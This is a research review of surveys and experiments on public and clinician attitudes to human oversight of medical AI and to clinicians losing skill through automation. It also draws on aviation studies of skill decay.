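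The exact pattern of the decline is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the decline was more even, with a smaller fall at the highest level of AI use. Adjustment should make little difference when people are assigned to versions at random, so this change makes the individual figures less reliable than the downward trend. The sample also did not represent the Chinese public. The researchers relied on participants to pass the survey on to people they knew, about two-thirds of participants were women, and 69% had a bachelor's degree.

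### Attitudes after the arrival of ChatGPT

A Swiss study found that people wanted more human oversight of AI after ChatGPT was released than before. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people at the beginning of 2022 and about 1,500 others in the summer of 2023. Respondents considered seven kinds of decision, including medical diagnosis, stopping a patient's therapy, hiring and releasing prisoners. For each one, they said whether AI should decide alone, AI should decide with a human checking, a human should decide with advice from AI, or a human should decide without AI.

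Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The share who preferred one of the two combinations of human and AI fell from 72% to 67%, mainly because fewer people wanted AI to decide with a human checking. Very few wanted AI to decide alone in either year. In 2023, about 40% wanted no AI involvement in the most serious decisions, including the medical ones. Women were more sceptical than men about AI in the medical cases, and the gap had widened.

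The study had no comparison group that had not heard of ChatGPT, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. The second survey is more than three years old, and people have had far more experience of AI since. Still, the study shows that demand for human control can grow while AI is improving rapidly. It also shows that many people who oppose autonomous AI would rather have a clinician work without AI than supervise it.

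### Women invited to breast screening

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a worldwide shortage of people to read mammograms. Programmes in which two people read each mammogram could ease the shortage by replacing one of them with AI.

*Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (Carter, Carolan and colleagues, 2023) reports on eight online discussion groups with 50 women aged 50 to 74. The women were generally enthusiastic and hoped that AI would find more cancers and deliver results sooner. They also insisted that human experts remain central and that the AI perform very well. Support for AI in screening increased over the two-hour discussions, but the women had watched a presentation about its potential and were more educated than average for their age.

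For *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, Omori, Basnayake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 clients of the screening programme in Victoria, Australia. They classed 13 as enthusiasts and eight as practicalists, who saw AI as a useful tool. Only two were traditionalists, who wanted human doctors in all circumstances. The other three were guardians, who knew more about AI than most and worried about its social and ethical risks.

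Some of the enthusiasts wanted AI because they had seen the limits of human readers. One woman, diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of an all-clear from screening, wished that AI had also looked at her earlier mammograms, as a check on the radiologist. People who want a human and a machine to work together may hope that each will catch the other's mistakes.

Support for AI varies between countries. Omori and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found strong support even for autonomous AI, while studies from the UK, the Netherlands and Italy found less. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most of the Serbian women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI. It also reports that Norwegian women preferred one radiologist working with AI, and that Dutch women wanted a radiologist to read first and AI second. That order would also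 keep radiologists in practice.

Patients who already have symptoms hold similar views. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a survey of 1,534 people at a breast clinic in 2024. About 61% accepted having a radiologist and AI read their mammogram, and 67% rejected having AI read it alone. Even if AI proved more accurate, 66% would prefer a radiologist to review the images. They could want this and still put accuracy ahead of human contact or tradition, because a less accurate reader can notice some cancers that a more accurate one misses. Having both could therefore be safer than having only the better one.

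### Why people want oversight

People may want a clinician involved to prevent errors, have someone accountable, get an explanation or be treated as a person. These wishes often go together, but different arrangements would satisfy them.

The women in Carter and colleagues' groups thought that experienced radiologists had an intuition for subtle or unusual changes that AI might lack. This is a reason to want a skilled clinician to examine the image rather than merely approve the AI's result. Whether human checks actually reduce errors is a separate question.

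Concern about errors does not fully explain why people want a doctor to be responsible. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 patients attending London hospitals for scans. Of these patients, 36% thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors, 29% thought it would make more, and the rest were neutral. Yet 71% thought doctors should be responsible when AI contributes to a medical decision. The researchers also found three groups of questions that patients tended to answer in similar ways, covering usefulness and safety, personal interaction, and how AI compares with doctors. The question about responsibility did not belong to any of them. This is modest evidence, because the sample was fairly small and only one question was about responsibility, but it suggests that people could come to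 trust AI's accuracy and still want a doctor to be responsible.

Patients are often unsure who would be accountable for an AI error. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interview studies, quotes a patient who called AI "just a tool". Patients in these studies also wanted a way to challenge and correct a machine's conclusions. In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, respondents said clinicians might blame AI for their own mistakes.

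In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 75% of parents and carers said the hospital should be responsible for errors by AI that no human had supervised. When AI assists a doctor, the public mostly blames the doctor for errors, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions, according to surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy*. A clinician who signs off AI results may therefore take on responsibility that they do not think is theirs.

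*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, *npj Digital Public Health*, 2026) reports experimental research on blame. Its first study compared reactions to medical harm involving AI, a doctor or both, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

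The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In the autonomous version, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited oversight role. In the sequential version, the AI produced a result and the doctor reviewed or built on it. In the interactive version, the doctor made an independent assessment and incorporated the AI's input into it. Participants blamed the hospital less and were less likely to complain in the interactive version.

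The sequential version is closest to the usual idea of a human in the loop, so the result suggests that people expect more of a doctor than a final review. An independent assessment also requires the kind of skill that doctors might lose by relying on AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but lower blame does not mean safer care, since a hospital could present AI this way while giving its doctors little time to form their own view.

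An explanation matters to many people, but its importance varies between studies. It had over a quarter of the weight in both Denmark and Singapore. In Zhang and colleagues' review, explainability was the most important feature in a South African study and the least important in a Chinese one. People who value an explanation may not need it from a clinician if the AI can explain its result well. A clinician who does not understand the AI's result cannot explain it, however long they spend with the patient.

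In the London survey, 93% of patients considered it important to be treated as a person, and 80% would not be satisfied with an AI decision that did not consider their feelings. The women in Carter and colleagues' groups valued physical touch, conversation and the chance to ask questions. Some of them realised, however, that they never meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram. They do meet the radiographer who takes the images, and a screening programme could automate the reading without replacing the radiographer. Keeping a second radiologist whom patients never meet would not give them someone to talk to.

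### Whether people would act on these preferences

Almost all of this evidence concerns hypothetical care. In practice, someone with an itchy rash might take the first available appointment, whether or not it included a clinician. Patients also rarely learn how accurate an AI system is or who has approved it, and they may not know that their clinic uses AI. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that choices in an online experiment may not match real behaviour.

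Zhang and colleagues cite research in which discrete choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, but none of the 27 studies in their review compared what people said about medical AI with what they later did. Stated preferences may also be easy to change. In an earlier experiment by Robertson and colleagues, cited by Bracic and colleagues, people were substantially more likely to choose AI if their primary care clinician nudged them towards it. In a real clinic, a trusted doctor's recommendation could matter more than any of the features compared in a conjoint experiment.

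There is some evidence that attitudes to AI affect what people do. Cambridge Judge Business School's article describes a study by Reis and colleagues in which participants reported symptoms for a fictional case. Those who believed they were writing to an AI system wrote worse reports than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. Although the case was fictional, the study observed actual reporting behaviour, and a poor report could lead even an excellent system to make a poor recommendation.

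The objection weakens precise forecasts the most. The American experiment does not establish that exactly 68% of patients would choose a clinic with a clinician over one without. The evidence for a general preference for human involvement is stronger, because that preference appears in several countries and in studies that used quite different methods. The preference also matters for policy even if patients would put up with less human involvement, since people may use unsupervised AI because it is the only care they can get or afford, even if they do not consider it acceptable.

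### The clinician people have in mind

For deskilling, a more serious gap is that these studies provide little evidence about how competent people expect the clinician to be. Bracic and colleagues told respondents only whether a clinician was present. They did not say whether this person was a nurse or a dermatologist, would examine the rash, could diagnose it without AI, or had the authority to overrule the AI. Respondents probably filled in some of these details themselves. Many may have pictured a competent doctor giving a second opinion, while others may have just wanted a person present.

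Respondents to the Danish and Singaporean surveys learned who was responsible for the decision, but not whether that person was capable of making it. The German descriptions mentioned doctors but not how skilled they were. In the Chinese experiment, Dr Zhang had 15 years of experience in every version. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it meant that no participant saw a less experienced doctor.

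Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, come closer to measuring how competent people expect physicians to be. They asked 3,915 people in the Netherlands how confident they were that physicians could tell AI-generated content from human content. Confidence averaged only 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 7. People with more confidence in physicians were more likely to expect automated decisions in healthcare to be helpful and fairer, although the associations were weak.

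Westerbeek and colleagues take this confidence as a sign that people believe in meaningful human oversight. It is an imperfect measure, because recognising that a machine wrote a passage and noticing that its diagnosis is wrong are different skills, and a doctor might have only one of them. The survey was also conducted only once, so people who already liked automation may have rated physicians' abilities more generously.

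A conjoint experiment could test why people value having a clinician involved by varying the clinician's skill along with the AI's performance. Some visits would include a clinician who diagnoses rashes accurately without help, and others a clinician who now struggles to do so. If people mainly want protection from errors, they should value the second clinician much less than the first. If they want company or someone to hold responsible, the difference might be small, and people would still value a clinician who could no longer catch the AI's mistakes.

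## What people say about clinicians losing skill

People may want a doctor to check medical AI without having considered whether the doctor will still have the skill to do it. A few surveys have asked the public about clinicians losing skill or a closely related concern, and patients have sometimes raised it in interviews and group discussions. Large percentages of survey respondents say they are concerned, but several of the questions are about over-reliance on AI rather than loss of skill.

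### A survey of American adults

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports a November 2025 online survey of 524 American adults. When asked which approach they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose AI that makes a diagnosis for a doctor to review. The rest had no preference or did not know.

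Almost nine in ten respondents put most trust in one of the two more popular approaches. Both need a doctor who can reach a diagnosis without AI, so deskilling would undermine them. Kirchberger did not ask whether respondents had thought of this. Respondents also had no information about how accurate each approach was and had to decide for themselves what a "complex diagnosis" meant. Kirchberger acknowledges that someone picturing a life-threatening emergency might have answered differently from someone picturing a puzzling chronic illness.

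In the result most relevant to deskilling, 81.1% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about future doctors relying too much on AI, and fewer than 4% were slightly or not at all concerned. However, the full question was about doctors who rely too much on AI "without critically questioning the AI's results". This describes bad practice, so it would be strange not to be concerned. Respondents could also have been very concerned either because they thought it likely or because they thought it unlikely but dangerous.

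The question is about over-reliance, not skill loss, so it does not cover a doctor who questions every AI result but can no longer tell which ones are wrong.

Of the respondents, 93.9% said it was essential or very important to know that a doctor had formal training in the limitations and potential errors of AI, and 85.1% wanted medical schools to make AI training compulsory. But they did not have to say what students should learn less of to make room for it. Kirchberger points out that medical courses are already crowded, so new material may replace some existing clinical training. Adding AI training could therefore give students less practice in the clinical skills they would need to supervise AI.

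The last main finding seems to suggest that the public would accept some loss of clinical skill. Kirchberger asked where medical education should put its primary focus, "assuming AI will reliably handle more technical tasks (like analyzing scans)". Of the respondents, 70.2% chose human-centred skills (empathy, communication and ethical judgement) and 29.8% chose clinical skills such as physical examination and surgery.

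This is weak evidence about which losses people would tolerate. The question offered only two options, and neither mentioned diagnosis, so people who wanted doctors to remain good diagnosticians had no obvious answer. It also told respondents to assume the AI was reliable, which removes much of the reason for doctors to keep technical skills. And people can want medical schools to concentrate on communication while still expecting every graduate to be able to examine a patient. Kirchberger accepts that the wording may have made respondents more optimistic about AI.

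The sample is another weakness. Kirchberger recruited through SurveyMonkey's commercial panel, whose members sign up to take surveys. Of the respondents, 65% were men, only 4% were under 30, and about 60% reported household incomes of at least $100,000. The published margins of error, roughly four percentage points either way for the main results, cover random sampling error but not the ways people who join such a panel may differ from the public.

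One result also raises doubts about how carefully people answered. Kirchberger asked them how their doctor had reacted in "that consultation when you discussed AI information on symptoms". All 524 gave an answer, and only 9% said none of the listed reactions fitted. Perhaps nearly all of them had discussed AI with a doctor, but some may have described a consultation that never took place.

### Asking patients about deskilling by name

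Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 68% of patients in the company's March 2026 poll were concerned about "deskilling" due to over-reliance on AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns* says that Ipsos questioned 254 patients. Wolters Kluwer calls the survey nationally representative, but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

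Patients were at least as concerned about other things. 75% were worried about unclear accountability for a poor outcome, 74% about privacy and data security, and 72% about bias. These figures are too close together to rank the four concerns reliably. Asking about worries one at a time is also limited because people can be concerned about everything. A patient who would gladly accept some deskilling in exchange for a shorter wait would count the same as one who would refuse.

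Many patients had probably never come across the word "deskilling". Some may have taken it to mean that doctors would forget how to diagnose, and others that doctors would become lazy or have less to do. The 68% therefore cannot be broken down by kind of skill loss.

The sponsor's commercial interest also matters here, because Wolters Kluwer's article names its own reference service, UpToDate, among the trusted databases clinicians use to verify AI output. Confirmation of the result by a group without a commercial interest would be useful.

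### What patients bring up in discussion

Interviews and group discussions give a better idea of what patients think doctors might lose. Several patients worried about what would happen if the technology stopped working. For *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021), Richardson, Smith and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 American patients between November 2019 and February 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Participants talked about systems crashing and criminals hacking them. One asked what would happen if doctors had grown used to AI reading results for them and "they don't have the skill of reading it".

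That remark could describe doctors who had forgotten how to read the results or who had never learned. Richardson and colleagues present it as part of a wider perception that doctors could easily become too dependent on AI, but do not say how many people shared that perception. Their participants may have been unusually alert to the problem, because nearly 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, for 17 years on average, and would have known that hospital computers fail.

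Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine heart patients for *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*. The patients came from two hospitals in England that had tried out software for interpreting stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans that help diagnose coronary artery disease. A few made the same connection, wondering whether doctors would lose diagnostic skill and what would happen if the software then failed. One wanted doctors and AI to work together so that a doctor could still "fall back on their skills and diagnose and evaluate on paper".

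The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and five of the software's developers, and found that patients worried about over-reliance much more than either group. The clinicians considered themselves better at diagnosis than the software and followed their own judgement when the two disagreed, which may explain why they worried less about depending on it. The patients were thinking about what might happen "after a while", as one put it, once staff had become used to the software being right.

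When patients in the English study talked about clinicians losing skill, they mostly had a computer failure in mind, though they also wanted clinicians always to check AI results. A hospital could prepare for a failure by keeping up a few doctors' skills or having a second system ready. Those measures would do little for a patient whose scan the software misreads while it appears to be working normally, because nobody would know they were needed.

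Members of the public have also raised the loss of diagnostic skill as a concern without linking it to a breakdown. *Perspectives on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Katirai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports on two online workshops held in 2021 with the 11 members of a patient and public panel in Osaka, Japan. The members wrote down their hopes and concerns about medical AI without input from the researchers, then grouped them and gave each group a title. One title was "Deterioration of doctors' diagnostic ability due to reliance on AI".

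This is the clearest case of lay people identifying deskilling for themselves, although they had earlier heard a talk by a researcher from a hospital AI project. It is less clear how much deskilling mattered to them. The panel produced 52 concerns, 13 of them in a theme with five titles, one of which was about diagnostic ability. Katirai and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 were about that. Other titles in the theme concerned the "true nature" of healthcare and what would happen if AI surpassed doctors, so some members may have worried more about AI improving than about doctors losing skill.

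In *AI in Neurological Health Care*, Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett (2026) report on two online focus groups held in Ireland in 2025 with 11 people who had neurological conditions, such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and four relatives of such patients. One participant said that some doctors do not know how to talk to people, and that handing everything over to AI could make them "even worse". Another expected clinical knowledge to decline as mental arithmetic did after the calculator: "People will lose knowledge because they no longer use it."

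Over-reliance and deskilling were one of the three main themes in the groups' concerns. Bedenik and colleagues chose their themes by how often participants referred to them, so this one probably came up repeatedly, but they give no count and quote only two people on skill loss. They had also asked everyone to watch a video from *The Economist* beforehand about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare, which may have prompted some of the worries.

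The same groups hoped that AI would improve conversations with doctors. One participant saw a consultant once a year for 15 minutes and thought AI could help them use that time well. If AI took over routine tasks, doctors could spend longer talking to patients and get more practice at it, or their employers could fill the time with more appointments.

An Australian experiment gives some reason to doubt the common assumption, also made in Kirchberger's question about medical education, that AI will leave communication to doctors. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 people two short summaries of the same consultation, one by a general practitioner and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The AI's summary seemed more empathetic to 61.8% of them, and 70.9% would rather have received it. A single pair of summaries is weak evidence,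 and writing a kind note is easier than breaking bad news in person. But if patients like what AI writes, doctors may write to them less and lose practice at explaining things in plain language.

### What clinicians fear, and for whom

In the Wolters Kluwer poll, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The difference could easily be due to chance. News reports have repeated both figures, often with a slight change of meaning. Lenharo, for example, writes that these doctors and nurses are worried about "losing their skills", but Wolters Kluwer describes the question as being about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. A doctor could be concerned about that and still feel confident about their own abilities. Lenharo also does not mention that Wolters Kluwer commissioned the poll.

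Many doctors seem more worried about other clinicians losing skill than about losing it themselves. In the AMA's 2026 survey of physicians, 88% had some concern about skill loss from reliance on AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*. While 70% were concerned about current medical students and residents, only 28% were concerned about losing skill themselves. The Wolters Kluwer poll fits this pattern, with 73% of clinicians somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source.

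People who worry about trainees mostly worry that they will never acquire skills (never-skilling), even though most surveys ask about losing them (deskilling). Physicians may be right that trainees are at greater risk, but people also tend to think that a danger applies mainly to others. Early-career physicians, who are closest to trainees, were somewhat more concerned about their own skills (35%), as were primary care physicians (34%).

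A survey of surgical staff and students in Jordan found a smaller majority. Safi, Abualhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, questioned 482 people in late 2025, about half of them medical students. They rated their agreement with the statement "I worry that AI could lead to over-reliance or deskilling of physicians":

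| Answer | Consultants and specialists | Residents | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.8% | 16.9% | 23.8% |
| Agree | 42.1% | 45.3% | 28.0% |
| Neutral | 24.2% | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 16.8% | 7.4% | 19.7% |

Overall, 56% agreed with the statement, but it combines two worries, and someone who feared over-reliance but not deskilling would have had to agree with it. Students were the most likely both to agree strongly and to disagree. They had the least experience of surgery, so their answers mainly reflect expectations. Worrying did not necessarily mean opposing AI, since 51% of the same respondents were willing to use it in their clinical practice.

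The British clinicians Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed about ECGs worried mostly about interpretation, and about doctors younger than themselves. One junior doctor described worries that people "born into that system" would lack certain skills. The consultant who considered losing skills a normal part of medicine still feared that AI would make doctors "lazy" and that they would "stop practising interpretation".

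Some of the other clinicians thought AI could teach ECG reading by highlighting the part of the tracing that mattered. They had just seen pictures from an algorithm the researchers were developing to do this. Most of the 23 thought it important to protect clinicians' skills, but only a few raised the more specific fears.

People also mentioned dependence on technology when researchers asked them very general questions. *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 38 clinicians, lecturers, students, AI experts and institutional staff in Tübingen, Germany, about the challenges and opportunities of medical AI. At least one person in each of the five groups mentioned dependence. This is only indirect evidence of a fear of deskilling, because hospitals can depend on a technology, as they do on electricity,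 without their staff having lost any skill.

### How often people think of it unprompted

People who aren't prompted about deskilling bring it up much less often than the surveys might suggest. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) convened a panel of clinicians, other staff, students, patients and carers at Geneva University Hospitals. At the first workshop, members wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what would make it more transparent. Of their 275 comments, the researchers classed only six as about deskilling or the loss of critical judgement, the fewest of any of the ten themes. They classed 82 as about regulatory, economic and environmental matters.

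Several of the prompts were about transparency, which partly explains the low number. Deskilling came up later, when the panel considered a specific tool that summarises documents for clinicians, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues credit the trainees with raising it. A concrete example may make the risk easier to see. At another workshop, 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, a higher share than for any other safeguard. The panel evidently cared a great deal about human review, but without an example in front of them, they seldom mentioned that the reviewers might lose the skill to do it.

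The Australian survey is similar. Zhou and colleagues invited people to add further concerns, and report comments about over-reliance and the erosion of clinical responsibility but none about doctors losing skill. The researchers used software to sort the comments into broad themes, so a few remarks about skill could have gone unreported, but many would probably have formed a theme. In the same survey, 90.9% agreed that clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces.

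These results are compatible with the 68% of patients in the Wolters Kluwer poll, because people can sincerely share a worry that they would not have thought of themselves. The polls suggest that most patients are concerned about deskilling once someone mentions it, although the evidence for this is one vendor's poll of 254 people. They do not support the claim that deskilling is among the public's main worries about medical AI.

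It is also unclear what people would give up to prevent deskilling. None of these surveys offered a choice between, for example, AI that finds more cancers and a rota that has radiologists work without AI to stay in practice. The experiments on oversight also did not include clinicians' skill as a feature.

Patients have mentioned clinicians losing skill in reading scans and test results, in diagnosis more generally and in talking to patients, as well as losing clinical knowledge. Only the worry about coping without AI after a breakdown appears clearly in more than one country. In their reported remarks about skill loss, patients do not mention surgeons' manual skill or doctors' ethical judgement, though the medical literature discusses both. This may reflect the topics of the discussions more than patients' priorities. The English patients had just been through a trial of software that reads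 heart scans, so they naturally thought about reading scans. Patients waiting for robotic surgery might well have talked about surgeons' manual skill.

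## Why more automation is expected to cause more skill loss

The worry about deskilling rests on a simple idea about practice. People stay good at what they do often, so a machine that takes over more of their work should leave them worse at it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When software does a task, clinicians get less practice at it.
2. Skills decay without practice.
3. The more of a task software does, the more practice it takes away.
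4. Therefore, more automation causes more skill loss.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) makes much the same argument mathematically. In its model, workers' long-run skill depends on their effort, and each worker increases effort until any more would not be worth it. AI assistance can fully substitute for effort, so workers with more assistance reach that point sooner and try less. The paper proves that they end up less skilled in the long run, in the sense that for any standard of skill, the share of workers who meet it is never higher with more AI than with less.

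The result assumes that AI replaces effort, so the model does not cover a radiologist who looks harder at a scan because software has flagged a doubtful spot. Even when skill declines, productivity falls in the model only under certain conditions, chiefly that the loss from deskilling outweighs what the AI adds.

### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from offering information to acting alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. The table below shows how the stages might apply when a radiologist searches a chest scan for small growths that could be cancer. Each row adds to the one above.

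| Stage | What the software does | What the radiologist still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Marks a spot on the lung | Looks for other spots, judges what they are, decides what to do and writes the report |
| Analysing it | Measures the spot and estimates the chance of cancer | Weighs the estimate against the patient's history, decides and writes the report |
| Deciding | Recommends another scan in three months | Accepts or changes the recommendation and writes the report |
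| Acting | Issues the report and books the scan | Nothing, unless someone asks for a review |

The model has a ten-point scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. In the chest scan example, software at level 4 would suggest a single plan. At level 5 it would carry out the plan if the radiologist approved, at level 6 it would go ahead unless the radiologist objected in time, and at level 7 it would act and then inform the radiologist. The AMA's three levels of autonomous AI cover roughly the same range.

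Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to consider four effects when choosing a level of automation: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. But designers cannot tell from the level alone which skill is at risk. A radiologist loses no practice at reading scans when software automatically sends out the finished report, even though this last stage is highly automated. Software that only marks spots on the scan is much less automated, but it takes over part of the search.

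### Which skills decay

Some skills decay much faster than others. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

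In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) investigated whether automation similarly affects pilots who fly all the time. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' hand-flying was still fairly good, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. As they approached the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand without any guidance, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. This difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a real difference. The pilots did less well in the busy period after an abandoned landing, when they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown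 conditions.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the computer, and only one did it without a significant error. Nearly all still remembered how to operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

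The researchers also secretly turned off the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced faults. Every pilot noticed when an altimeter began to lag, but the five who did not check it against the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots whose regular training sometimes included handling puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

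By analogy, a doctor who relies on AI might keep the ability to steer an endoscope but become worse at working out a diagnosis. The study is limited evidence of decay because the researchers had no record of how well these pilots navigated before they began using automation. Navigating and diagnosing faults may also be harder than holding an altitude.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a later study of airline pilots, *Flying the needles*, which found that automation also erodes fine-motor flying skills. Casner and colleagues limit their conclusion to pilots who first learned to fly well by hand, so it may not apply to pilots or surgeons who train with automation from the start.

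### Whether checking counts as practice

Automation takes away less practice if people work through the task themselves to check the result. For example, when the computer works out where to begin a descent, airlines expect the crew to make a rough calculation of their own.

Casner and colleagues found signs that many pilots do not follow the computer so closely. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, 20% of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The pilots who followed the computer's work may have stayed in practice, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot rule out that some people concentrate less well than others, with or without automation.

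An experiment with students gives better evidence about cause, because it measured their skill at the start. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, taught students with no flying experience to plan flights using a circular slide rule, then randomly assigned them to three groups. All of them used the slide rule in the first and last of five sessions, which were two weeks apart. In between, one group kept using it, one used a computer program that did the calculations, and one alternated. The 46 students who finished got these average scores with the slide rule:

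| Group | First session | Last session | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| Program in between | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

Students who had used the program lost twice as much skill as those who had kept using the slide rule, a statistically significant difference. The experiment does not show whether using the program was better than no practice, because no group took a complete break. The students had also only recently learned the skill, and it may fade faster than one that a doctor has used for 20 years.

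Even the students who practised every time got worse. Volz did not tell them whether their answers were right, so they could have repeated the same mistakes for weeks. Radiologists similarly may not learn for months, or ever, whether a spot was cancer. AI could help by giving its opinion on each scan after the radiologist has recorded theirs. This would provide far more feedback than most radiologists get now, although wrong feedback could cause mis-skilling.

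Tsim and colleagues warn that students who passively accept AI output can learn its errors, even when they use AI for a suitable task. In their account, the important factor is who does the reasoning. If a student does not know how to interpret a scan, AI does the reasoning for them and they cannot check it, whereas a student who knows more can use the same output to test their own interpretation. The software's level of automation could be identical in both cases.

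Evidence from other technologies is mixed. Two reviews cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. The same paper cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. The calculator findings are reassuring, but those students also had teachers, and a clinic that buys AI to save time may not provide any teaching. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also suggests that generative AI may differ from calculators because it can do the reasoning and writing as well as the calculation.

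Checking also becomes harder to sustain as software improves. Casner and colleagues point to growing evidence that people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. Two programs with the same level of automation could therefore affect skill differently, because clinicians have less reason to look closely at the more reliable one.

### Whether higher levels take away more practice

Higher levels of automation take away more practice if everything else is equal, but in hospitals it often isn't. For example, one hospital might let software report a third of its chest scans without a radiologist, while radiologists read the rest unaided. Another might have software mark spots on every scan before a radiologist sees it. The first hospital uses a much higher level of automation, but its radiologists still do a full search on two-thirds of the scans. Radiologists at the second hospital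 may never search an unmarked scan.

Skill loss also depends on which scans the software reports. If it reports only the obviously normal ones, the radiologists see a higher proportion of difficult cases and might become better at them. But they would also see fewer normal lungs, which they need to know well to recognise an abnormal one.

Researchers in other fields have also questioned whether the level of automation determines what happens to workers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real workplaces. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) reports that critics of Braverman's theory of industrial deskilling similarly argue that technology does not reduce skill in a fixed or proportional way. It cites Holm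 and Lorenz's finding that AI reduces workers' autonomy when it is used to give them orders, which suggests that how employers use the software also matters.

Employers also decide how much practice workers get. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm that keeps a worker involved in a task the AI does better loses some output in the short term, but the worker gains skill. The better the AI, the more output the firm loses by keeping the worker involved. A hospital could therefore give its doctors less and less practice as its software improves, without deciding to move to a higher level of automation.

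### Why the relation need not be a straight line

Even if more automation causes more skill loss, each increase in automation may not cause the same amount. The American requirement that radiologists read 960 mammograms every two years implies that some amount of practice is enough. If so, radiologists could give up some of their reading with little effect on their skill, then lose skill quickly once they fell below that amount.

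Volz's experiment leaves open whether skill falls in proportion to automation. The alternating group used the program in two of the three middle sessions. If skill fell in proportion to use, their scores should have dropped by about 33 points, and they dropped by 36. This is close to a straight line, but with only 12 to 18 students in each group, a curve could fit just as well. The experiment also varied how often students used automation, not how much of the task it did.

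Greater skill loss may not always cause more harm, because doctors also need the skill less often as automation increases. Even a small decline can affect many patients when a task is only partly automated, since doctors still need the skill every day. If the task is fully automated, they may lose nearly all of the skill but need it only when the system fails.

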